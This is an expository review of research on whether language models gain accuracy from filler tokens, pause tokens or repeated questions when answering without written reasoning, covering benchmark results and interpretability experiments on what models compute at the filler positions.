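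This test used only random numbers as filler. In other tests after training, counting raised accuracy by 2.0 points and ellipses by 1.7. Most of Baherwani and colleagues' tests used 1,000 problems, too few to establish differences of this size with confidence. The types of filler that had helped most before training were "lorem ipsum" text, which raised accuracy by 3.5 points, and the NATO alphabet (alpha, bravo, charlie), which raised it by 2.9. After training, they lowered it by 1.6 and 1.7 points.

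Training also changed which filler the model wrote. On multiplication, it settled on NATO words, colours and fruits after about 30 steps. On a second task, calculations with five to seven operations, its choices kept shifting until late in training, but its final gain over answering without filler wasn't much larger. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that training finds useful filler because the choice affects the answer. But training never applied an advantage to that choice, and NATO words remained among the model's most frequent choices on multiplication even though they ended up lowering accuracy. The pattern of choices may just be a side effect of changing the weights.

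#### More varied attempts

Filler had a small effect on pass@8, the share of problems a model solves at least once in eight attempts. On multiplication, pass@8 was 1.07 points higher with the model's own filler than without filler, while accuracy on a single attempt barely changed. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that the model uses filler to explore several candidate answers within one pass, but have no direct evidence.

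They acknowledge that more variety between attempts would be enough to explain the result. A model with an independent 50% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will succeed at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time, while a model that always gives the same answer gains nothing from more attempts. The filler could make the answers more varied, since the model can write different filler each time.

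### Pause tokens

Goyal, Ji and colleagues introduced trainable pause tokens in *Think Before You Speak* (2023). They inserted the tokens into text during pretraining and after the prompt during fine-tuning. *Catch Your Breath* (2025) reports that Goyal and colleagues found consistent gains only when both stages included pauses.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, added pauses only during fine-tuning. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on written solutions and compared different places for the pauses:

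| Fine-tuning | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 51.4% | 65.2% |
| Pauses between prompt and response | 50.5% | 66.6% |
| Pauses between reasoning steps or lines of code | 53.9% | 67.7% |

Pauses between the prompt and the response, where filler tokens would go, helped slightly with code and hurt slightly with math. Pauses between steps helped with both, but Kim and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the pauses affect training. Normally the last token of a step has to predict how the next step begins. With a pause it doesn't have to, so fine-tuning overwrites less of what the model has already learned. In a small network that learned one set of sequences and then another, pauses reduced the final loss on the first set from about 6 to 1.5. When Kim and colleagues trained the Qwen model to write the pauses between steps itself, the gains disappeared. Pauses can therefore improve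 fine-tuning without teaching a model to use them for hidden computation.

### Abstract chain of thought

Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, gave the extra positions a richer training signal. Their method, abstract chain of thought, adds 64 new tokens to the model's vocabulary. The model writes up to 128 of them before it responds. The new tokens start with random vectors and no meaning, and the model learns to use them in three steps:

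1. The model trains on sequences that contain a question, a written chain of thought, a row of abstract tokens and a response. The abstract tokens can attend to the written reasoning, but the response can't. Information from the written reasoning can therefore reach the response only through the hidden states at the abstract tokens. The tokens are random in the first round, and the model chooses them in later rounds.
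2. The model chooses abstract tokens from the question alone, then trains on them together with the correct response. Steps 1 and 2 alternate for three rounds.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model writes abstract tokens and a response, and another language model grades the response. Unlike in Baherwani and colleagues' experiment, training adjusts the probabilities of the abstract tokens as well as those of the response.

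The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The token counts include both the reasoning and the response.

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None; the model reasons in writing | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Written reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 |
| Pause tokens | 78.6% | 142 |
| Abstract tokens, step 3 only | 82.0% | 118 |
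| Abstract tokens, steps 1 and 2 | 88.0% | 173 |
| Abstract tokens, all steps | 90.8% | 144 |

The full method came within two points of the accuracy of written reasoning while using less than a tenth of the tokens. Reinforcement learning alone didn't raise accuracy above the starting model's, either for this model or for two smaller ones. The first two steps, which use written reasoning to shape the hidden states, therefore seem essential at this amount of training.

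The pause-token result is harder to interpret. Ramji and colleagues inserted 128 pauses, which left only about 14 of the 142 tokens for the response. The pauses thus replaced nearly all of the reasoning that the starting model wrote out. Measuring a gain from filler would require comparing the pauses with an immediate answer, which the paper doesn't do.

On harder problems, abstract tokens may not replace written reasoning at all. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the full method scored 24.4%, compared with 25.6% for trained written reasoning. But the full method's outputs averaged 3,438 tokens, of which at most 128 were abstract. The rest were ordinary text, where the model could still have reasoned in words.

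#### Why these tokens aren't pure filler

An abstract token chosen from a set of 64 can carry up to six bits, so a sequence of 128 can hold up to 768 bits about the problem. Abstract tokens can also add depth to the computation, as written steps do, because each chosen token goes back into the model at the first layer.

Ramji and colleagues' other experiments suggest that the model uses this freedom. Performance improved as they enlarged the vocabulary from a single token, which would be pure filler, then levelled off and slightly declined. Shuffling the abstract tokens before the model responded reduced accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%. This drop suggests that the sequence carries information, although an unfamiliar order could be harmful in itself.

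### Training the hidden states at identical tokens

In *SPOT*, Chu, Hao and colleagues (2026) kept the extra tokens identical and supervised their hidden states instead. They replaced about 30% of the paragraphs in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's written solutions with a single pause token each, then trained a copy of the model on the shortened solutions. An additional loss pulled the copy's hidden state at each pause towards the original model's hidden states for the missing paragraph. This gave the hidden computation a training target, which imitating Opus 4.5 couldn't provide.

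Without this matching loss, the model did worse than before training:

| | Grade-school math (GSM8K) | AIME 2025 | Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 89.6% | 36.0% | 50.1% |
| Pauses without matching | 86.7% | 24.0% | 34.3% |
| Pauses with matching | 92.7% | 39.3% | 54.6% |

These results fit the idea that models need intermediate targets to learn to use filler, but the models still wrote out much of their reasoning around the pauses. A second stage of training also favoured short, correct solutions, which may explain part of the improvement.

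Another comparison makes it less clear why matching helped. The matching loss is essentially the average squared distance between the pause's vector and the vectors of the missing tokens, so it should pull the pause's vector in the same direction as a loss whose target is the average of those vectors. Yet when Chu and colleagues used the average as the target, accuracy on AIME 2025 was only 15.7%. Something other than the content of the target, perhaps the strength of the loss, must have a large effect.

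*DART* (2025) uses a less detailed target. It matches the model's internal activation only at the last word before the answer, and reports a good balance of accuracy and speed. The paper acknowledges that this may miss information in the intermediate steps.

Higher accuracy after such training doesn't prove that a model uses what it computes at the extra positions. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a chess model trained first with a staged curriculum to reason in continuous hidden vectors, then with reinforcement learning. Interventions on the vectors gave no evidence that the model relied on their content before or after reinforcement learning.

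### Written steps that can run in parallel

Baherwani and colleagues' training experiments cover one model and a few synthetic arithmetic tasks. They also leave out the ingredient that worked for 3SUM, a mixture of filler and parallelizable chains of thought. Multiplication would suit such a mixture. For 1234 × 5678, the written steps could be:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 1234 × 8 | 9,872 |
| 1234 × 70 | 86,380 |
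| 1234 × 600 | 740,400 |
| 1234 × 5000 | 6,170,000 |

Each product depends only on the question, and the products add up to 7,006,652. Half of the training examples could include these products, and the other half could have filler in their place.

Four-digit numbers might be too easy for this test. Deng and colleagues taught the much smaller GPT-2 Small to multiply them without written steps or filler, by removing the steps in stages. A large model might likewise learn to answer immediately, leaving nothing for filler to improve. The test would need numbers long enough that the same training without filler still failed.

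## Whether off-the-shelf language models gain from filler text, 2023 to 2026

Baherwani and colleagues couldn't train Qwen3-235B to use filler, but several other large models benefit from it without that training. The first tests, in 2023, suggested that language models don't benefit from filler, with one puzzling exception. Two years later, different tests showed clear gains in newer models.

### The null results of 2023

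In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked whether written reasoning helps a model through its content or only through the extra computation it allows. They gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model eight multiple-choice tests and collected 100 chains of thought for each question. Then they replaced the reasoning with a row of ellipses and asked for the single most likely answer. They varied the length of the row in steps of five tokens, from zero to the length of the longest of the 100 chains.

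The ellipses didn't raise accuracy on any of the tests. On TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, long rows lowered it slightly, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text in training. But most of the tests left little room for a gain, as the model's accuracy without filler shows:

| Test | Content | Immediate answer | Written chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | algebra word problems | 28% | 43% |
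| TruthfulQA | questions that invite misconceptions | 59% | 63% |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% |
| OpenBookQA | elementary science | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge | harder grade-school science | 88% | 90% |
| LogiQA | logic questions from a civil service exam | 42% | 43% |
| ARC Easy | easier grade-school science | 96% | 96% |
| HellaSwag | completing a text | 71% | 66% |

Even written reasoning added less than five points on seven of the eight tests, and it clearly helped only on AQuA. AQuA's questions have five options, so the 28% accuracy of immediate answers isn't far above the 20% expected from guessing, and the problems may have been too hard for filler to help. Later tests also routinely included solved examples with filler before the answer, but this prompt had none.

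In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, Sachan gave models three solved examples and had them write the filler themselves before answering, for instance by counting to 20 or reciting the alphabet. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing on math problems and often made mistakes in the filler, such as skipping a number.

Sachan also tested the GPT-3 family on thirteen tasks from Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Filler didn't raise the probability that the models assigned to the correct answer, a measure that can reveal changes too small to alter the answer itself. Sachan later considered these tasks a poor choice because they mostly require sequential steps, which filler can't supply.

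The "mostly" in the title refers to GPT-4. Filler raised its accuracy by about ten percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and a second version of the prompt gave a similar result. On the other three math tasks (addition, greatest common divisors and quadratic sequences), GPT-4 improved only slightly, if at all. Sachan had no explanation for the difference. Filler didn't help when Greenblatt later tested GPT-4 on other math problems, so the effect may be specific to GSM8K or to the version of GPT-4 that Sachan used.

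These null results apply to particular models, tasks and prompts, not to transformers in general, since Pfau and colleagues soon trained small transformers that did use filler.

### Clear gains in newer models

For *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt tested 17 models with a simple prompt. Greenblatt instructed the model to answer immediately with just a number and explained that filler tokens would follow the problem. The problem came next, followed by a line such as "Filler: 1 2 3 … 300". Ten solved examples in the same format preceded the real question. For Claude models, Greenblatt also started the reply with "Answer:", a technique called prefilling, so that the model couldn't begin by reasoning in text. For models that didn't allow prefilling, "Answer:" came at the end of the question.

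Claude Opus 4.5 immediately answered 80 to 90% of the problems in well-known competition sets and did as well on hard ones as on easy ones, which suggests that it had memorized the answers. Greenblatt therefore assembled 907 mostly easy problems from less well-known sources, mainly the American middle-school competition MATHCOUNTS and Hungarian high-school competitions. A second set consists of random arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations on numbers between −99 and 99.

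Opus 4.5 gained on both sets:

| Filler counts up to | Arithmetic | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | 46.8% | 45.2% |
| 30 | 56.5% | 49.0% |
| 100 | 58.7% | 50.5% |
| 300 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 1,000 | 55.5% | 51.5% |
| 3,000 | not tested | 50.2% |

Most of the benefit on arithmetic comes from the first 30 numbers, and very long counts start to lose some of it.

With filler, accuracy on the 907 competition problems rose from 45.2% to 51.0%, a gain of about 53 problems. Greenblatt used the same problems in both conditions and compared the answers with a paired test. By that test, chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 2.4 million comparisons. If the conditions had used different problems, it would do so about once in 75. Pairing removes much of the random variation because a model mostly gets the same problems right with and without filler. The paired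 result implies that roughly 80 answers changed from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong.

#### The tokens or the announcement

A reader of the post suggested that the prompt might help by cueing a careful answer, regardless of the filler tokens. Greenblatt tested this on the competition problems. When the prompt mentioned filler but none followed, Opus 4.5 scored 45.8%, about the same as with an ordinary prompt. With filler but no mention of it, the model scored 50.4%, so the gain comes from the tokens themselves. The choice of filler made little difference for this model, which scored 50% with ellipses and 51% with 300 words of "lorem ipsum".

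#### Repeating the question

Greenblatt also tried repeating the problem several times instead of adding filler. The copies add no new information, but they aren't strictly filler because they contain the problem. Every position in the second copy can draw on the whole question, as with the copied input in Pfau and colleagues' 2SUM-Transform task.

The table compares prompts that contain the question once, the question once with filler, or several copies of the question. The filler is a count to 100 for arithmetic and to 300 for competition problems, and the repeated prompts contain ten copies for arithmetic and five for competition problems.

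| Model | Arithmetic: once | Filler | Repeats | Competition: once | Filler | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% | 37.0% | 44.0% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% | 46.1% | 53.3% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
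| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 14.2% | 20.2% | 20.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% | 19.2% | 18.4% | 19.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% | 28.2% | 30.4% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.2% | 15.0% | 15.5% | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% |

Filler text and repeating the question help the strongest Claude models about equally. Some other models gain only from repeats. GPT-5.2, for example, improved by more than eight points on arithmetic with ten copies of the question but by about one point with filler, which could be chance. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-235B gained from neither on arithmetic.

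Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with counting as filler, although repeating the problem raised it to 68.3%. The scoring may explain the drop. Users can't turn off this model's reasoning, and in a later experiment Greenblatt marked any Gemini response that came with reasoning as wrong. If the arithmetic test used the same rule, and the filler made the model reason on half of the problems, a true accuracy of 64% would be recorded as 32%.

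#### Which models gain

The oldest model with a measurable gain is Claude 3 Opus, which rose from 19.2% to 21.9% on competition problems when the prompt contained five copies of the question. This result alone is weak evidence, because one like it should turn up by chance about once in 64 tests, and Greenblatt ran this test on 21 models. But the next Claude models showed much clearer gains, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise from 20.9% to 26.1%. Greenblatt tested these older models only with repeated questions, so it's unclear whether filler would have helped them too.

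Greenblatt suspects that models become able to use repeated copies of the question at a fairly sharp threshold of ability, while their use of filler improves more gradually. Accuracy on immediate answers is at best a rough guide to that threshold. GPT-5.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 20.9% with one copy of the question, but GPT-5.1 fell slightly to 20.3% with five. GPT-5.1 is the newer model, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee a gain either.

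Still, part of the change since 2023 must come from the models, not just from better tests. Greenblatt ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with the same prompts and problems as the newer models, and none gained from filler. But GPT-3.5 solved only 6.7% of the arithmetic problems, so its result is weak evidence.

Other results are mixed. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that filler improved question answering and math in models of various sizes, and that smaller models gained more. It also compares checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and concludes that models acquire the ability in pretraining. However, the best type and amount of filler differed between models, and choosing each model's best setting after seeing its results can make chance differences look like gains. The language models in *The Temporal Residual* (2026) gained nothing from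 filler unless they had trained with it.

### Questions that chain facts together

Greenblatt's math problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and filler might help only with that part. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tests a different skill, using questions that chain facts together. One question requires finding Nikola Tesla's age at death (86) and then the element with that atomic number (radon). Another requires three lookups, from Alexander Pushkin's age at death (37) to the 37th US state to join the union (Nebraska) to that state's flower (the goldenrod).

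A count from 1 to 300 raised accuracy considerably:

| Model | Lookups | No filler | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 17% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 5% | 7% |

Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%, so Opus 4 could hardly answer the three-lookup questions in either condition. No model did much better than chance on four-lookup questions. Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5 on two-lookup questions, which Greenblatt suggests may be because Opus 4 is larger.

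The Gemini results are also uncertain because the service that ran the model might sometimes have failed to report its hidden reasoning, which would make its immediate answers look better than they are. Greenblatt put the chance that this had significantly inflated the results at a bit under 10%. The model's poor scores on questions with four lookups are evidence against it, since reasoning would have made those questions easy.

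Each lookup in a chain depends on the one before, and filler can't add layers to a transformer. The gains therefore suggest that these models already had enough layers for many of the questions they got wrong. The models may have more trouble recalling facts than chaining them. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts into the prompt, together with several copies of the question, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every question that required two or three lookups and more than 75% of those that required four.

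Filler also helped when the models had to add several facts, which they can look up independently. It helped little with two-term sums, because Gemini 3 Pro already got 86.7% of those right without filler (89.0% with it). In a harder version, the model must name the element whose atomic number is the sum. One question used Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly in 20% of attempts without filler and 80% with it.

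The same experiments show that repeating a question can provide much of the benefit that solved examples normally do, as well as extra computation. On sums of two facts, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% when the prompt contained neither solved examples nor repeats. Repeats alone raised this to 84.7%, nearly the 85.7% it reached with ten examples and repeats together. Greenblatt couldn't explain why repeats had this effect.

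### Gains in open-weight models

Filler had barely helped DeepSeek V3 on Greenblatt's arithmetic problems. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks found much larger gains for the same model on other tasks. Their prompts contained five solved examples, each with filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
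| Two facts | atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a fact | last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | see below | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

In the last task, the model has to follow a short chain of equations. One problem includes ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, where ab and da are each a single variable, and asks for 3da − 79. The model has to double 51 and subtract 21 to get 81, then triple 81 and subtract 79 to get 164. The question contains everything the model needs, so this gain doesn't come from recalling facts.

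Each of these steps needs the result of the previous one. The largest gain therefore came on the kind of problem where Pfau and colleagues had least reason to expect one, because their small networks had failed to transfer sequential steps to dots. But the chain is short and always has the same form. A model with dozens of layers may complete it in a single pass, and filler may make that more reliable. Brauer and colleagues also looked inside the models for the intermediate results.

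The net gain from filler matters more than the number of corrected answers. On the two-fact task, with counting as filler, DeepSeek V3 correctly answered 135 of 1,500 questions (9%) that it had got wrong without filler. But the reported significance level implies that about 84 other answers went from right to wrong, so the net gain was only about 3 percentage points.

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler on the one-fact task, but accuracy was about 10 points lower with numbers or letters in scrambled order. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the filler mainly has to avoid disrupting the model. Kimi K2.5, a later version trained to reason in writing, also improved with filler when the researchers suppressed that reasoning, from 39% to 48% on the two-fact task and from 31% to 46% on systems of equations. Qwen 3 480B, a model of comparable scale, improved only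 on the letter task, from 43% to 47%.

### Why the results differ between tasks and prompts

Baherwani and colleagues compared 13 models, using a count from 1 to 100 as the only filler and ten solved examples. Their two main tasks were arithmetic of the kind Greenblatt had used and the multiplication of two four-digit numbers. The table shows nine of the models.

| Model | Arithmetic | Multiplication |
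|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% → 22.8% | 92.0% → 95.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
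| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

Each accuracy comes from at most 1,000 problems, so changes of two or three points may be due to chance.

#### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

GPT-5.5 solves nearly every problem immediately, so filler can improve its score very little. When a model already scores high, though, a gain of a few points can remove a large share of its errors. Kimi K2.5 gained 3.1 points on multiplication, which removed more than a third of its errors.

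Qwen3.5-397B got no multiplication problems right when the prompt contained no solved examples, with or without filler. Several open-weight models also did badly on arithmetic, and none of the seven that Baherwani and colleagues tested clearly improved at it with filler.

Low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, however. DeepSeek V3.2 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at arithmetic without filler, yet only Sonnet 4.5 improved with it. One possible reason, which nobody seems to have checked, is that more of the problems DeepSeek solves immediately are special cases, such as expressions that multiply everything by zero. If so, it may be further from solving ordinary problems than its accuracy suggests.

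Whether DeepSeek models gain from filler depends on the task, which explains much of the apparent disagreement about them. Neither Greenblatt nor Baherwani and colleagues found a clear gain on long arithmetic expressions, although they tested different versions of the model. The gains occurred on multiplication, short systems of equations and questions about facts.

#### The type of filler and the number of examples

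With ten examples in the prompt, nearly all of the 17 types of filler that Baherwani and colleagues tried helped Opus 4.5, and none hurt it. Qwen3-235B was more selective. On a third task, counting the variables in a piece of code, every type helped it. On multiplication, the effect of about 100 filler tokens depended on how many solved examples came first:

| Solved examples | Average change over 17 types | Types that helped |
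|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.9 points | 12 |
| 2 | +1.6 points | 16 |
| 10 | +0.8 points | 12 |
| 20 | +0.1 points | 9 |

Without examples, the types of filler differed widely in their effects, and some hurt performance considerably. The most harmful, such as random numbers and the digits of pi, were among the best with five or ten examples. Testing one type of filler with one prompt can therefore miss a gain or find one that disappears under slightly different conditions. Some of the many combinations will also look good by chance, so Baherwani and colleagues give more weight to recurring patterns than to any single comparison.

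Filler can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to computation. On multiplication, Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% with ten examples and no filler, but close to 0% when the filler was a list of animals, fruits or colours, because the words made it abandon the short answer format and produce very long outputs. Fibonacci numbers raised its accuracy by 1.5 points. The way a provider runs the model can affect accuracy more than filler does. The same model scored 90.6% on the researchers' own machines and 99.3% through an online service.

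#### A second instruction

Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler helps a model follow an extra rule while it multiplies. The model had to write "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. With filler, Opus 4.5 did so for 44.5% of odd products, up from 33.5%, and its accuracy on the other problems didn't fall. Filler produced no significant gain on harder rules, which depended on the remainder after division by 3 or 7.

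The odd-number rule takes very little calculation, because a product is odd only if both factors are. Opus 4.5 can surely tell whether a number is odd, so its low score without filler suggests that it often failed to apply the rule. Filler might help with applying the rule as much as with the arithmetic. Qwen3-235B never wrote "N/A" without filler. With filler, it wrote "N/A" in 98.8% of the relevant cases, but its accuracy on the remaining multiplication problems fell from 69.4% to 52.1%.

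### Gains that come from discarding answers

Baherwani and colleagues measured their largest gain in Claude Opus 4.6. Its accuracy on arithmetic rose 30 points with filler, from 61.7% to 91.7%, though almost all of this increase could be an artefact.

Models told to answer immediately sometimes write out their reasoning first. Baherwani and colleagues discard these outputs to measure what a model can do without written steps. But a model is more likely to reason in writing when a problem is hard, so the remaining answers come mostly from easy problems. Suppose that filler has no effect and that a model would get 62% of 1,000 problems right if it answered them all immediately. If it reasons in writing on 900 of them and immediately answers only the 100 easiest, it might get 92 of those right. Its measured accuracy would then be 92%, which would look like a 30-point gain from filler.

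Opus 4.6 reasoned in writing in about 90% of its outputs when it had to produce the count itself. The margins of error imply that, after discards, only about 80 of 1,000 answers remained with filler, compared with about 410 without it. The two accuracies were therefore measured on different sets of problems, and both are probably too high. If the model had answered every problem immediately after the filler, its accuracy could have been from about 7% to 99%, depending on how it did on the discarded problems.

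The results for Opus 4.5 suggest how large the distortion can be. When the model wrote its own count, it reasoned in 61.1% of its outputs, and its accuracy on the rest was 67.4%. When Baherwani and colleagues prefilled "Answer:" after the filler, leaving the model no opportunity to reason in text, visible reasoning fell to 0.3% of outputs and accuracy to 57.0%. Accuracy without filler was 45.8%, so the gain from filler shrank from about 22 points to 11.

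Anthropic's interface doesn't allow prefilling for Opus 4.6, so this remedy wasn't available. A different setup reduced the share of outputs with reasoning from 90.4% to 68.2%, and accuracy fell from 90.7% to 80.8%, as expected if much of the score came from selecting easy problems. The model's gain on multiplication, from 65.7% to 72.8%, is more credible because the margins of error imply that nearly all 1,000 answers counted in both conditions.

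Baherwani and colleagues note that this problem may affect their results for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and in their summary they report gains of up to 13 points, not 30. When a model doesn't allow prefilling, testers can try to block reasoning in other ways. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Redwood Research used special prompts and restricted the output format to get immediate answers from 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5.

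Selection can also affect tests in which a model writes its own filler. Kimi K2.5 followed the instruction to do so in 71% of attempts, and Brauer and colleagues report its accuracy on those attempts. On systems of equations, accuracy rose from 28.7% to 45.8% when the model counted to 25. The other 29% of attempts may have involved harder problems, but prefilled filler gave almost the same gain, from 31% to 46%, so selection probably doesn't explain it.

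GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are the most recent OpenAI and Anthropic models in these filler comparisons. Their results don't clearly show how filler affects arithmetic, because one model makes almost no mistakes and so few of the other's answers counted. A forum post from August 2026 tested what the newer models Claude Fable, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol can do in a single pass. To measure a filler gain in models this strong, researchers will need harder problems than four-digit multiplication and a reliable way to prevent written reasoning.

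## What happens inside current models at the filler positions

Filler tokens might raise a model's accuracy because the model works on the problem at the filler positions and uses the results in its answer. They might instead help without holding any information about the problem, for instance by changing how attention spreads over the rest of the prompt. Accuracy alone can't show which explanation is right, so researchers have examined the hidden states of open-weight models. In DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, the filler positions hold intermediate results that influence the answer. In Qwen3-235B, at least some of the gain has another cause.

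### Attention through the filler

A position's attention weights add up to 100% at each layer, so researchers can measure what share goes to the question, the filler and the rest of the prompt. *Reading Between the Dots* measures these shares in DeepSeek V3 on problems that add a number to a numerical fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93.

With or without filler, the position that produces the answer gives 70 to 90% of its attention to the instructions and solved examples, but filler changes where the rest goes. Without filler, attention to the question peaks at 15.8%, in layer 40 of 61. With filler, the question gets 3 to 4% at that layer, while a row of ten dots gets 13% and a row of 100 gets 18%. The dots give 5 to 12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and dots late in the row give about a fifth of their attention to earlier dots. Much of the information about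 the question therefore seems to reach the answer position through the dots.

Attention weights alone are weak evidence because some tokens receive attention without contributing information. A long row of tokens right before the answer might do the same.

### Facts at the dots

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see which tokens each hidden state at the dots would predict, as Bharadwaj had done with a small 3SUM network. They considered only number tokens and counted how often the top-ranked one was the value they were looking for.

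One of their questions asks for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, or 74 + 6 = 80. For questions of this kind that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with ten dots, each value was easiest to read at a different place:

| Value | Best place to read it | Top-ranked number there |
|---|---|---|
| First fact (74) | the label "Filler:" before the dots, layer 50 | 78.7% |
| Second fact (6) | one of the dots, layer 51 | 57.8% |
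| Sum (80) | the answer position, layer 59 | 88.5% |

The first fact appears at the start of the filler, the second further along, and the sum just before the answer. The filler positions mostly hold the two facts, and the addition seems to finish at the answer position.

When the model answered incorrectly, both facts were usually still readable but the sum was not. Across the whole filler region, the sum was among the top ten numbers for 54% of the correct answers and 15% of the incorrect ones. The model had mostly recalled the facts and then failed to add them. This may be why filler raised its accuracy by only about three points on this task, since the dots give it more room to look up facts it can already recall.

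### Transplanting cached states

A value can be readable at a dot without affecting the answer. Brauer and colleagues tested for an effect by moving hidden information from one problem to another. As a transformer processes text, it stores two vectors for each position at each layer. The key vector determines how strongly later positions attend to that position, and the value vector is the information they receive from it. Later positions can get information from earlier ones only through this store, called the KV cache.

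The researchers ran the model on two questions that add the same number to different facts, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 (35 + 93 = 128) and the atomic number of silicon plus 93 (14 + 93 = 107). They then replaced the cached vectors at the filler positions of the Mozart question with those from the silicon question, leaving the Mozart question itself in place. If the model uses what it stored at those positions, 107 should become more likely.

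The table shows how the other problem's answer ranked among all possible next tokens before and after the transplant, and how often the model gave that answer.

| Task | Pairs of problems | Rank before | Rank after | Gave the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number, 100 dots | 500 | 96 | 11 | 13% |
| System of equations, 100 dots | 409 | 236 | 15 | 6.4% |
| Two facts, only the first differs, 50 dots | 405 | 88 | 18 | 7.4% |
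| Two facts, only the second differs, 50 dots | 436 | 90 | 32 | 2.8% |

Complete swaps are rare, probably in part because the answer position can still read the original question. On the one-fact task, they rose to 22% when the model had solved the silicon-type problem but not the Mozart-type one.

Disruption alone wouldn't raise one particular number from 236th place to 15th, but the transplanted vectors might also disrupt the model. On the systems of equations, the transplant changed 34.7% of the answers, and most of the new answers weren't the other problem's answer.

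In the two-fact task, the row of 50 dots and its label took up 53 positions, and the logit lens had found the first fact at 12 of them. Transplanting only those 12 had 93% of the effect of transplanting all 53. Transplanting the other 41 moved the answer by only 12 places and never produced a swap. The model therefore gets the fact from the positions where the lens finds it.

This is much better evidence than the frozen-layer test on small networks, but it doesn't prove that the stored values cause the gain in accuracy. The model might use the dots for work that it would have done just as well at the answer position without them. A more direct test would block attention from the dots to the question and check whether the gain disappears.

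### A gain without access to the question

Baherwani and colleagues ran that test on Qwen3-235B. They used an attention mask to stop the filler positions from attending to anything before the filler, while the answer position could still attend to both the question and the filler. With this mask, the hidden states at the filler positions are practically the same for every problem, so they can't contain any work on a particular one.

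The model multiplied four-digit numbers under three conditions:

| Prompt and filler | No filler | Filler | Filler cut off from all earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solved examples, counting | 57.3% | 60.9% | 60.7% |
| No solved examples, counting (another run) | 41.8% | 47.2% | 48.8% |
| Ten solved examples, random numbers | 64.3% | 66.4% | 68.4% |

The gain persisted every time. A gain of 3.6 points on 1,000 problems could be due to chance, but filler also improved a more sensitive measure, the log-probability of the correct answer. In the first run, filler raised it by 0.63 without the mask and 0.64 with the mask.

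Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler changes how the model distributes attention, or that the positions themselves matter. Whatever the cause, the model can't have been doing the multiplication at the filler positions.

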